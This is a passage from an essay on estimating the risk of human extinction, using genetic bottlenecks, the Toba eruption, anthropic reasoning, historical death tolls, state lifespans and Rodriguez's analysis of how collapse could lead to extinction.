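The human rows assume 24 years per generation. A long bottleneck leaves a strong signal, but a crash to 1,280 breeding individuals that lasted only 500 years would affect fewer than 1% of pairs. DNA is therefore poor evidence about short disasters unless almost nobody survived them, and most of the catastrophes that forecasters worry about would be short.

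The elephant seal also shows how much an effective population size can differ from a head count. Commercial sealers killed so many between 1810 and 1860 that people thought the species was extinct by the 1890s, but a few animals had survived on Guadalupe Island. In *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event*, Hoffman, Vendrami and colleagues (2024) used DNA from 96 seals to compare three possible population histories. The best fit was a six-generation bottleneck with an effective size of 6. An older estimate put the number of living seals in 1890 at 20 to 100, which is 3 to 17 times that effective size. The present effective size is about 2,600, and the 2010 population of some 225,000 seals was about 86 times that.

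We can't convert an effective population of 1,280 into a number of living people without knowing the ratio between them. At three living people for each effective one, it would mean 3,840, and at ten it would mean 12,800. A forecasting question that defines extinction as fewer than 5,000 people would count the first case as extinction but not the second, even though the population survived in both.

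### Did human ancestors fall to 1,280?

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people with a new method, FitCoal. They concluded that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for 117,000 years, which brought them close to extinction. They cited a gap in the African and Eurasian fossil record at about the same time as supporting evidence.

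The fossil gap is weak support for a bottleneck. *Did our ancestors nearly die out?*, a commentary, notes that the fossil record for this period is sparse anyway. In *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, Ashworth quotes Chris Stringer, a specialist in human evolution who reviewed the paper, as saying that several sites show people living there during the supposed bottleneck. He thought this could mean there was no bottleneck, or that it affected only part of the human population.

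The genetic argument depends on the site frequency spectrum, a count of how many genetic variants appear once in a sample, how many appear twice, and so on. The spectrum reduces a large amount of DNA to a short list of numbers, and quite different population histories can produce almost the same list. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, tested whether this had caused FitCoal to infer a false bottleneck. They calculated the spectrum that the proposed bottleneck would produce, then used another program, mushi, to find a history without sudden jumps in size that gave nearly the same spectrum. That history had only a mild decline.

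Deng and colleagues then simulated genomes under the mild history and tried three methods on them. Relate and MSMC2 recovered roughly the right history. FitCoal inferred a sharp, severe bottleneck that wasn't in the simulated history, even though the team had given it the exact expected spectrum to rule out sampling noise. They concluded that the reported bottleneck was probably a statistical artefact.

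They also raised a simpler objection, that a real bottleneck 900,000 years ago should show up in everybody, whereas Hu and colleagues had found it only in African populations. Non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, and even the deepest split among African populations is less than 400,000 years old, so people alive today share their ancestors from 900,000 years ago.

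Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fitted the data worse than one without it. Both models assumed that all human ancestors belonged to a single population in which anyone could mate with anyone.

That assumption may be wrong. When a population divides into groups, ancestral lines in different groups can't meet while the groups are separated, so coalescence rates change even if the number of people doesn't. The anthropologist John Hawks found through simple modelling that a deep separation of groups would reproduce the pattern in the genetic data. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) presents a method that can often distinguish a divided population from one whose size changed, because the two differ in how coalescence times vary between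 neighbouring stretches of DNA.

They applied it to one genome from each of 26 present-day populations. In the best-fitting history, two ancestral populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 290,000 years ago. They contributed 79% and 21% of modern ancestry. The larger contributor went through a strong bottleneck just after the split, and no model without that bottleneck fitted comparably well.

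This gives the original claim little support, because the dates are too far apart. Part of the gap arises because Cousins and colleagues assumed 29 years per generation, while Hu and colleagues assumed 24. Using 24 would move the split to about 1.24 million years ago, still some 300,000 years too early. The second population also had an effective size of about 39,000 in this model. If the first had died out, modern humans would not exist, but other humans would still have existed. Cousins and colleagues can't rule out several splits or continuous mixing, and *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa* fitted models with migration between early groups.

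Members of the original team defended their method in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), running ten billion simulations to check how accurately FitCoal and mushi calculate the expected spectrum. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched the benchmark in 194 of 215 categories and was at most one generation out in the rest, while mushi's estimates were off by about two orders of magnitude. When Zhou and colleagues simulated genomes with a severe bottleneck, FitCoal recovered it but mushi did not. They also reported no significant difference between the bottlenecks inferred for African and non-African populations, which would answer the simpler objection if it holds up.

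The simulations show that FitCoal finds a bottleneck when there was one, but they don't answer the main objection, which is that it can also find one when there wasn't, as Deng and colleagues had shown. A forecaster needs the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable FitCoal's result is if the bottleneck happened than if it didn't. Suppose, using invented figures, that FitCoal reports a severe bottleneck 95% of the time when there was one and 60% of the time when there was only a mild decline. The Bayes factor is then about 1.6, which would raise a 20% credence in the bottleneck to only 28%.

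The accuracy check could still matter, because if Deng and colleagues used mushi to calculate the spectrum they gave to FitCoal, that input may have been faulty. But a faulty input wouldn't explain why other methods have failed to replicate the bottleneck, as Deng and colleagues report, or why the bottleneck model fitted worse in the direct comparison.

On present evidence, the severe version is more likely wrong than right, but a milder decline remains plausible. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* inferred a tenfold fall in effective size, from 100,000 to 10,000, about 980,000 years ago, although it assumed a single sudden drop in an undivided population.

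### Toba

Toba, a volcano on the island of Sumatra, produced the largest eruption of the past two million years. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that sulphur from the eruption had blocked sunlight and caused a period of cold, called a volcanic winter, that reduced the human population to a few thousand. The proposal seemed to explain why living people are genetically so similar.

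The strongest signs of a bottleneck in roughly this period are in people of non-African descent, and Ashworth attributes them to the small size of the group that left Africa. That explains much of the genetic pattern better than a worldwide volcanic winter, which should have left a comparable mark on African populations. But genetics can't rule out a brief disaster, because a sudden crash that lasted a few centuries might leave no visible mark on any population, as the 500-year row of the table shows.

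Archaeology and lake sediment are better suited to the question, because they can show what happened in the years around the eruption. At Pinnacle Point, on the coast of South Africa, archaeologists found microscopic glass from Toba at a site where people had lived before the eruption and went on living afterwards. At Shinfa-Metema, in the Ethiopian lowlands, people seem to have coped with drier conditions by eating more fish. Researchers found Toba's ash in sediment from Lake Malawi, but no sign of severe cooling in East Africa.

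These places may have escaped the worst effects. Climate model estimates of the cooling range from a few degrees to more than ten, depending largely on the amount of sulphur assumed, and the effects would have varied by region. People nearer to Sumatra may have fared much worse. But extinction requires everyone to die, so even a few well-dated sites with survivors are strong evidence about how lethal the eruption was, and they suggest that P(K | H) is low even for an eruption as large as Toba.

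### How a near miss should change a forecast

A near miss is evidence that severe catastrophes happen, which raises the probability of another. It is also evidence that a population can survive one, which lowers the probability that the next will be fatal. The columnist's argument uses only the first effect.

Suppose Hu and colleagues are right, and human ancestors suffered one such episode in the past 930,000 years. If such an episode had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the implied extinction rate would be about 1 in 1.9 million a year, or 0.005% per century. With a 90% chance, it would be about 0.01% per century, the same as the starting point suggested by the lifespans of other species. So even if the near-extinction happened, forecasters have little reason to raise that starting point, unless survivors' records leave out many similar episodes.

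The proposed bottleneck was also very long for a near miss. A population of 1,280 breeding individuals would have survived for 117,000 years, or almost 5,000 generations. Applying the survival bound method to those years alone gives a 1 in 10 bound of about 1 in 51,000 a year. If the bottleneck was real, our ancestors were surprisingly resilient even when their population was smallest. Some people doubt the bottleneck for this reason, and Ashworth mentions uncertainty about how such a small population could have survived.

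The seals' recovery was more straightforward. There were about 350 by 1922, when they gained legal protection, and their numbers later grew explosively. Hoffman and colleagues studied 219 animals from a rehabilitation centre and found no link between inbreeding and body mass, blubber thickness or susceptibility to disease. Their simulations suggest that the bottleneck removed many harmful mutations from the population, although harmful mutations also strongly affected its later growth. The seals benefited greatly because people largely stopped killing them, whereas human survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic might have to recover while the hazard continued.

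The woolly mammoths of Wrangel Island, in the Arctic Ocean off Siberia, recovered from a severe bottleneck but later died out. Rising seas cut them off about 10,000 years ago. In a 2024 analysis of 21 mammoth genomes, the geneticist Marianne Dehasque and colleagues estimated that the island population descended from at most eight breeding animals. It grew to 200 or 300 within about 20 generations and then stayed stable for roughly 6,000 years. Mildly harmful mutations accumulated while natural selection removed the worst ones. About 4,000 years ago the mammoths disappeared, apparently suddenly, and nobody knows why. Inbreeding doesn't seem to have caused a steady decline, so perhaps the cause was a disease or a run of bad weather, which a larger or more widespread population would have survived.

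Forecasting whether a population will survive an initial collapse is different from forecasting whether it will survive indefinitely. For thousands of years, a forecast looking less than a century ahead, as a forecast of human extinction by 2100 does, would have counted the mammoths as survivors. A forecast of their long-term future would have had to include the risk of remaining a small population confined to one island.

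Bottlenecks identified from the DNA of living species all ended in recovery, because populations that died out left no descendants to sequence. Researchers can study the bottleneck in the extinct Wrangel mammoths only because cold ground preserved their DNA. Steller's sea cow, a giant relative of the manatee, disappeared within about 27 years of its discovery by Europeans in 1741. An estimate of the chance of recovery needs to include such failures.

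### The anthropic shadow

Humans examining their own past face a version of the same problem, called the anthropic shadow. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that it makes people systematically underestimate the risk from impacts, supervolcanoes, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. The effect matters mainly for the recent past, since life would have had time to recover from a disaster 500 million years ago.

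Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 20% chance of a giant eruption over some period, and half of such eruptions kill everyone. Eruptions then strike 200 planets and leave 100 of them empty. Of the 900 planets that still have people, 100 have an eruption in their geological record. Survivors who pooled their records would put the chance of an eruption at 11% instead of the true 20%. If 99% of eruptions were fatal, only 2 of the 802 planets with survivors would have an eruption on record, and the estimate would fall to 0.25%.

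The arithmetic is correct, but it may not determine what the survivors on any one planet should believe. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that nobody could discover a past catastrophe that had permanently wiped out life on their planet, but denies that this biases estimates based on the historical record. The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument using a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. People who still see a blue sky after a million years will, on average, have unrepresentative records, but seeing the colour gives them no information about the risk beyond what they could already learn from the record.

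The same reasoning works for the eruptions. If 1,000 dangerous planets each had a 20% chance of an eruption and 1,000 safe ones each had a 2% chance, 800 dangerous planets and 980 safe ones would have no eruption. People on a planet with no eruption on record should therefore have a credence of 800/1,780, or 45%, that their planet is dangerous. This holds whether eruptions kill everyone or nobody, because the same planets escape eruptions in both cases.

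A defender of the shadow can reply that people could only have found themselves on a planet with survivors. Suppose every eruption is fatal. Then all surviving planets have clean records, whether dangerous or safe, so a clean record is no evidence of safety and the credence should stay at 50%.

The disagreement is about whether being alive is itself evidence. More of the safe planets still have people on them (980 against 800), and counting that as evidence brings the credence back to 45%. This seems right. A soldier who has crossed a field a hundred times unharmed has good reason to doubt that it is mined, even though a dead soldier couldn't conclude the opposite. The analogy is weaker for catastrophes before there were any people, because the soldier existed before the first crossing. So Thomas's side has the better argument about human history, but a forecaster shouldn't be certain of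 it.

Even if the shadow is real, it may not matter much for this century. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends it but estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by only a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave at least millions of years. Turchin worries more that a sterilising catastrophe could be long overdue, so that a surprisingly small human action would set it off. The columnist could use that argument, but would still have to identify the overdue catastrophe and explain how iron in the sea would trigger it.

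### A bound that avoids the problem

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for a limit on how often planets are destroyed or permanently sterilised that would hold even if human survival were no evidence at all. The possible causes they considered include vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light, and a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. In their view, our survival doesn't even rule out that a typical region of space suffers vacuum decay every 10,000 years.

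The survival of other planets is some evidence, because people would still be here if Mars had been destroyed. The planets from Mercury to Neptune have kept their ordinary form for 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. These observations limit how likely strangelets and similar hazards can be, but not how likely vacuum decay is, because light from a distant destruction would arrive at the same moment as the destruction.

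Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to argue that vacuum decay is rare. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, when many habitable planets were already much older. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough to produce a planet as late as ours, and most observers would live on planets that had formed early.

Let τ be the average time between catastrophes at a given place. The chance that a region survives until time t is exp(−t/τ), so the number of observers on planets formed at time t is proportional to the rate of planet formation at t times exp(−t/τ). If τ were one billion years, a planet formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang would have been about 60 times as likely to reach any given age as one formed at 9.1 billion years. The unknown time that intelligent life takes to evolve cancels out because it has the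 same effect on early and late planets.

Using published estimates of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out an average time between planet-ending events (τ) below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. They rounded the second figure to at most one event per billion years, or about 0.00001% per century. The calculation assumes a roughly constant rate, and they expect better data on planets to change the result only modestly.

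The bound also limits the risk from particle accelerators, which some people had feared might create a strangelet or trigger vacuum decay. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions, and an earlier safety report estimated that natural collisions would cause any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Dividing one in a billion by 1,000 gives a risk from accelerators of at most one in a trillion a year.

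The argument works for accelerators because collisions of the same kind have occurred in nature for billions of years. It doesn't extend to nuclear war or engineered microbes, which have no such natural counterpart. The bound also doesn't cover natural disasters that leave the planet habitable, such as an eruption that killed every human but spared the bacteria.

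## Using the record of mass death and collapsed states

Written history covers only the past few thousand years, but in that time wars, famines and epidemics have killed a measurable share of the people alive at the time, and hundreds of states have ended. Some people predict human extinction by extending the pattern of past death tolls until it reaches 100%. Others point out that every earlier civilisation fell, and conclude that ours will fall too and that everyone will die as a result.

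### Seventeen disasters

In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour. He divided each death toll by the world population at the start of the event. This gave him 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. He then kept only the 17 that lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1%.

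| Event | Years | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 27.2% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 14.9% |
| An Lushan Rebellion, China | 755–763 | 4.6% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 3.1% |
| Spanish flu | 1918–1920 | 2.2% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico | 1545–1548 | 1.7% |
| Great Famine, Europe | 1315–1317 | 1.7% |
| Deccan famine, India | 1630–1632 | 1.4% |
| Chinese famine | 1333–1337 | 1.3% |
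| Famines in east-central China | 1907–1911 | 1.3% |
| Smallpox epidemic, Mexico | 1519–1520 | 1.3% |
| Great Bengal famine | 1769–1773 | 1.2% |
| Famine in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–1879 | 1.2% |
| Chalisa famine, India | 1783–1784 | 1.2% |
| Doji bara famine, India | 1789–1793 | 1.2% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 1.1% |
| Qin wars of unification, China | 230–221 BC | 1.0% |

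Steinhardt warns that many of the historical numbers are guesswork. He also mentions the Toba eruption as a prehistoric event that cut the human population by 97%, but the archaeological evidence is against a fall that large.

Eleven of the 17 disasters happened after 1500, a rate of about 0.02 a year, or two a century. Steinhardt found that the frequency of disasters killing at least a share r of humanity was roughly proportional to 1/r, so disasters ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common. That puts the rate for disasters killing at least 10% of humanity at 0.002 a year, and the chance of one in the next 25 years at about 5%.

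The 10% figure comes from the fitted curve. None of the eleven disasters since 1500 killed as much as 4% of humanity. The only two disasters that killed more than 10% were the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian. Two in the roughly 2,250 years since the Qin wars is about 0.0009 a year, a bit less than half of Steinhardt's rate. With so few events, that gap could easily be due to chance.

Reporting bias is a bigger worry. The years before 1500 make up more than three-quarters of the period but contain only six of the 17 disasters. If the record were complete, disasters would have become about six times as frequent after 1500. Steinhardt thinks it more likely that many earlier disasters went unrecorded, because even famines seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, when better technology should have made them rarer.

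The unrecorded disasters were probably the smaller ones, since a famine that killed 1% of humanity could easily have left no surviving account, while chroniclers could not have missed the Black Death. If disasters of that smaller size had always been as common as they have been since 1500, there would have been about 47, compared with two that killed more than 10%. Frequency would then fall about 23-fold for each tenfold rise in severity, and the 1/r curve would be too flat.

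No event on the list began after 1945. Smaller disasters also became less frequent. Steinhardt counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the 20th century but only one of each in the second half. He credits better food production and storage for the fall in famines, and American dominance, which he fears may be ending, for the fall in wars. The rate may well have dropped, but the gap since 1945 is only mild evidence of that, because a gap that long would have about a one in five chance of occurring even at an unchanged rate of 0.02 a year.

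### Extending the curve to everyone

If the same curve extended to extinction, a rate of 0.002 a year for disasters that kill 10% of people would imply a rate of 0.0002 a year for disasters that kill everyone, or about 2% a century. Many people would consider a risk of about that size serious, but this estimate doesn't identify what would cause the extinction.

At that rate, though, about 40 extinctions should have occurred in the past 200,000 years. The chance of none occurring is exp(−40), or about 1 in 235 quadrillion. The steeper curve, adjusted for missing disasters, gives a rate of about 0.4% a century. That implies seven or eight expected extinctions and about a 1 in 1,800 chance of none occurring. So either the pattern stops holding somewhere before 100% mortality, or the rate used to be far lower than it is now.

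The rate could well have been lower for most of the past 200,000 years, when people lived in small, scattered groups, with no ships to carry a plague between continents and no states to fight world wars. If the rate of 0.0002 a year has applied only since the Qin wars, humans had a 64% chance of surviving to the present. If it has applied for 10,000 years, the chance is about 14%. So although the survival bound works well for ancient hazards, it can't rule out the extrapolated rate for the modern world.

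A better reason to doubt it is that the 1/r pattern implies that half of all disasters that kill at least half of humanity would kill everyone. It puts disasters that kill at least half of humanity at one every 2,500 years, and disasters that kill everyone at one every 5,000. The formula has no limit at 100%, so it also gives a rate of 0.0001 a year for disasters that kill 200% of humanity. Nor does it account for how hard it is to kill the last few people.

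Another formula can fit the same history but give a completely different frequency for extinction. If frequency is proportional to (1 − r)/r, the ratio of survivors to dead, it follows 1/r almost exactly for small disasters but falls to zero as r approaches 100%. The table sets both curves to one disaster every 50 years at the 1% level.

| Share of humanity killed, at least | Interval if frequency follows 1/r | Interval if frequency follows (1 − r)/r |
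|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 years | 50 years |
| 10% | 500 years | 550 years |
| 27% | 1,350 years | 1,830 years |
| 50% | 2,500 years | 4,950 years |
| 99% | 4,950 years | 490,000 years |
| 100% | 5,000 years | never |

The second curve is only an illustration, and "never" is no more believable than "every 5,000 years". But the data stop at 27%, so nobody could use them to choose between the two curves. The essay *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* describes an earlier analysis that fitted 111 types of curve to war deaths between 1816 and 2014, as shares of the world population, and got astronomically low annual probabilities of extinction. That result also depends on the parts of the curves where there are no wars to fit.

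A list of death tolls doesn't show whether a hazard would weaken as deaths mount, so to judge what happens between 27% and 100%, a forecaster has to ask what would be killing people at that stage. The causes on Steinhardt's list tend to weaken. A famine leaves fewer people to feed, a war runs short of soldiers, and, as Steinhardt notes, a new pathogen that kills too many of its hosts has nowhere left to spread. His exceptions include pathogens that survive for a long time outside a host or live harmlessly in another species. A hazard that doesn't weaken, such as a long darkening of the sky, could go on killing after an ordinary epidemic would have burned out.

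Disasters also combine. The Black Death struck Europeans already weakened by famine, and drought, hunger and disease caused many of the deaths in China's Taiping Rebellion. The columnist who expects ocean seeding to end humanity could fairly say that dead seas might cause a famine, the famine a war, and the war an epidemic. That is a reasonable argument for a death toll of several per cent, but it leaves out how the last 1% of eight billion people, or 80 million, would die.

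Steinhardt mainly uses the record to ask which new technologies resemble past causes of mass death. He looks for things that are global in scale from the start, that copy themselves, or that coordinate in groups, and he thinks AI has the last two properties. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a disaster within 25 years that kills a tenth of humanity. The published version, *analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, adds that other new technologies have not caused such disasters, which should lower the estimate for AI. Neither version extends the curve to 100%.

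### How long states last

The argument from fallen civilisations starts from the true premise that states don't last. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) lists start and end dates for more than 440 states over about 5,000 years. It defines a state as a set of central institutions that extract resources from a territory's people by force and impose rules on them.

Researchers disagree about whether states become more likely to end as they age. Samuel Arbesman studied 42 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600 in a 2011 paper and found, as Kemp reports, that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. In 2023 Marten Scheffer and colleagues, including Kemp, examined 324 pre-modern states from MOROS and 291 from Seshat, another historical database. In both sets, the risk that a state would end rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off, according to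 Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

The larger samples make it more likely than not that states age to some extent. This ageing is much milder than human ageing. A person's risk of dying doubles roughly every six or seven years, as Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) points out, and does not level off after a couple of decades. The rise in states' risk might also be partly an illusion, because historians are most likely to have missed states that lasted only a few years, and leaving them out would make young states look safer than they were.

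How these studies define an end matters more for a forecast of extinction. MOROS includes complete breakdowns of political and economic life, but also Rome's change from a republic to an empire and coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Kemp says the dates reveal little about the kind of ending, and he hopes a later version will separate real collapses from changes of ruler. He left out 30 societies because their dates were too uncertain or they weren't clearly states. These include the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), which are among the most famous examples of collapse.

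Conquest may be the usual way states end. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of large states in the Old World, in which about 30% broke down from within and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The exact share shouldn't carry much weight because it comes from a simulation. Kemp, whose book *Goliath's Curse* appeared in 2025, said in an interview carried by NZCity that states can fade slowly or turn into something new, and that only a few simply collapse.

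These changes may have been painful, but a population that gets a new king or stops paying taxes has not died out. The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Each time their population and maize harvests fell and violence rose, and Resilience reports that each recovery was slower than the last. Pueblo people still live in New Mexico, and millions of people in Guatemala and Mexico speak Mayan languages. In some places the end of a state made most people better off, because the state had been taking so much from them.

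The claim that "every past civilisation fell" supports a forecast that present states will also end, perhaps within a few centuries. To predict extinction from it, the columnist would also need to show that the people usually died along with the state, and that this could happen everywhere at once. No past state governed the whole world, so the record contains no direct test of the second point.

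### When nearly everyone did die

In some places, most of the people did die or disappear when their society ended, and these cases are a harder test of the first point.

The worst is the depopulation of the Americas after 1492. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Koch and colleagues that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90% of the Indigenous population. They estimate that the population fell from about 60 million to about 6 million by 1600. Because the deaths were spread over more than a century, they appear in Steinhardt's list only as two Mexican epidemics that killed 1.3% and 1.7% of humanity.

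The people of the Americas had never been exposed to these diseases, and they faced conquest, forced labour and hunger at the same time. A tenth of them survived, and their descendants now number in the tens of millions. However, some smaller peoples, such as the Beothuk of Newfoundland, ceased to exist as communities. The colonisers mostly wanted land and labour, so this history is weaker evidence about what would happen if an enemy wanted everyone dead.

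The Norse population of Greenland had disappeared completely by about 1450. Settlers from Iceland arrived in the 980s and probably numbered between 2,000 and 3,000 at their peak. They abandoned the smaller of their two main settlements in the 14th century, and the last written record of the other describes a wedding in 1408. Researchers still debate how much the colder climate, the decline of the walrus ivory trade and isolation from Norway each contributed, and how many people sailed away rather than died. The Inuit survived on the same coasts, where they hunted seals with better equipment for the cold.

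Genetic evidence doesn't support the popular account of Rapa Nui, which used to be the standard example of a society that destroyed itself. In that account, the islanders cut down their trees, ran out of food and went through a population crash in the 1600s, before Europeans arrived. In 2024 the geneticist J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues published the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. They found no sign of a severe crash in the 1600s. The population seemed to have grown steadily from the island's settlement until the 1860s. A brief fall might not show up in DNA, but the popular account describes a large and lasting one.

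The documented crash came later, in the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru carried off a large part of the population and the few who returned brought smallpox. By 1877 only about 110 people remained on the island. Their descendants now number in the thousands. The island is therefore a better example of recovery from a population of about a hundred than of ecological suicide.

In these cases, the groups that vanished were small and confined to a few places. A group of 2,000 can disappear after a few bad decades, whereas a continent that lost 90% of its people still had millions left. The vanished groups would be a good guide to what followed the columnist's ocean seeding only if it first reduced humanity to roughly the size of Norse Greenland.

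### From collapse to extinction

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, tried to work out how small the surviving population would need to be for humanity to die out. She defined civilisational collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government for more than six months. She then asked whether people would die out within about a generation, leaving aside any later catastrophe.

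She thought extinction was exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but buildings and climate were unharmed. She thought it very unlikely if 90% died in a nuclear war that also wrecked infrastructure and cooled the planet, leaving 800 million people, and still fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. This range is far above the 100 to 1,000 people she takes as the minimum for enough genetic variety to recover, because small groups would also face droughts, disease and failed harvests.

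Rodriguez's argument begins with a "grace period" after a catastrophe. Survivors could live on stored food for between a year and a decade, and would have tools, fuel and books while they learned to farm, hunt or fish. The best evidence against this comes from lost explorers. The Franklin expedition, with more than 100 fit and well-supplied men, died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers who already know how to feed themselves where they live. She also checked a popular survival handbook and found most of the knowledge that the explorers had lacked.

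The other part of the argument is arithmetic. If survivors live in n separate groups, and each has a probability p of dying out, the chance that all die out is pⁿ. Here are some of her examples.

| Survivors | Groups | Chance that each group dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 800 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 0.03% |
| 8 million | 80 groups of 100,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 800,000 | 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
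| 800,000 | 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 0.02% |
| 800,000 | 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

The formula requires the groups' fates to be independent, and Rodriguez says that correlation would make extinction more likely than her figures suggest. If there is a 10% chance that some shared condition, such as a persistent pathogen, dooms every group, the chance of extinction is at least 10%, whether there are 80 groups or 80,000. So the small numbers in the table mean only that extinction by many separate misfortunes is very unlikely. The likelihood of a shared cause depends on the hazard, and the forecaster needs a mechanism to estimate it.

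Rodriguez calls her work a first step and says she spent only an hour or two on some of the questions, including whether survivors would kill each other. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that she may still have spent more time on the problem than anyone else. This is a reason to treat the exact thresholds as tentative.

Some readers who replied to her thought she was too pessimistic, and others thought she was too optimistic. One argued that the death of half of humanity would do less harm than she expected, because it would halve the need for food as well as the workforce, and survivors could keep the better half of the farms and power stations. This reader noted that the Black Death did not reduce food production per survivor, and saw the real danger in future wars with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of engineered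 disease, and billions of drones hunting down survivors. Another expected workers to stay at home during such a deadly pandemic, which would bring industry down, and feared that starving people might then eat wild species to extinction. A third doubted that fighting would stop once there was enough food, because people also fight for power and revenge.

### What is different now

Earlier collapses were local, and neighbours who didn't depend on the failed state could carry on. Today most people depend on a single world economy for food, fuel, medicine and spare parts. Links between systems save money in normal times, because a hospital or power company that is short of something can borrow from another, but they also let a failure spread. Rodriguez describes an experiment in which participants ran an imaginary company that supplied electricity to ten cities. When participants could move surplus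 power between cities, their systems were 35 times as likely to fail in all ten at once.

In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer says that modern technology and international trade may make states more stable, and that nobody knows whether the 200-year pattern applies to modern states. In a University of Exeter announcement, he also warns against assuming that modern societies are immune to what brought down earlier ones. Trade can feed a country after a failed harvest, which medieval villages could not count on, but a breakdown in trade would now hurt nearly everyone.

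The share of people who could live without this economy has fallen sharply since the time when almost everyone farmed or foraged, but the absolute number may not have fallen. Rodriguez's one to two billion subsistence farmers outnumber the entire world population of 1789, which Steinhardt puts at 927 million. But many of these farmers buy seed, fertiliser or fuel, and some would lose their land to hungry people from the cities. If farming failed altogether, the Earth might support only about 10 million hunter-gatherers, according to one estimate Rodriguez cites. Billions of people would die, but the surviving population would still be more than a hundred times the size of her danger zone.

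A connected economy therefore raises the likely death toll of a collapse much more than it raises the chance of extinction. That could change if subsistence farming disappeared, as in the future Baum imagines. Rodriguez cautiously estimates that after a catastrophe that killed half of humanity, more than 50 million people would still have the skills, land and tools to feed themselves. She assumes that at least a tenth of the surviving subsistence farmers could keep farming, and a forecaster who thinks a particular hazard would stop them needs to explain how.

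## Choosing between reference classes that disagree

The lifespans of mammal species suggest an extinction risk of about 0.01% a century. The curve that Steinhardt fitted to past disasters gives about 2% if a forecaster extends it to a disaster that kills everyone. These estimates differ 200-fold because they are based on different past cases, so a forecaster who wants to start from a base rate must first decide which cases the next century resembles.

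### The narrowest class with enough cases

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and the outcome can have a different frequency in each. Hans Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which adequate statistics exist. Loui (1986), in *Computing Reference Classes*, illustrates it with a New York Mets home baseball game in which Dwight Gooden is pitching and Keith Hernandez is batting. Suppose a forecaster knows how often the Mets win at home, and how often they win at home when Gooden pitches, but has no figures for Hernandez. The rule then selects the home games that Gooden pitches.

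The difficulty is deciding what counts as "adequate". Each added detail makes the past games in the class more similar to tonight's but leaves fewer of them. The narrowest class contains only tonight's game, which hasn't been played yet, so it has no results to count.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg, whose system Loui programmed, dealt with this by giving each class a range instead of a single figure. If the range for all home games is 30% to 50% and the range for a narrower class is 0 to 100%, the two don't conflict, and the forecaster uses 30% to 50%. If the ranges are 40% to 80% for the wide class and 10% to 60% for the narrow one, they do conflict, and the forecaster uses the narrow class's range. If the ranges are 40% to 80% for home games and 30% to 70% for games with Hernandez, they also conflict, but neither class contains the other, so the forecaster can use neither range and has to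 look for a third class.

Forecasts of extinction run into both problems. There is no recorded case of people spreading a million tonnes of iron a year on the sea, so the narrowest class for the columnist's claim is empty and its range is 0 to 100%. The wider classes, such as new technologies and past changes in the oceans, overlap without either containing the other.

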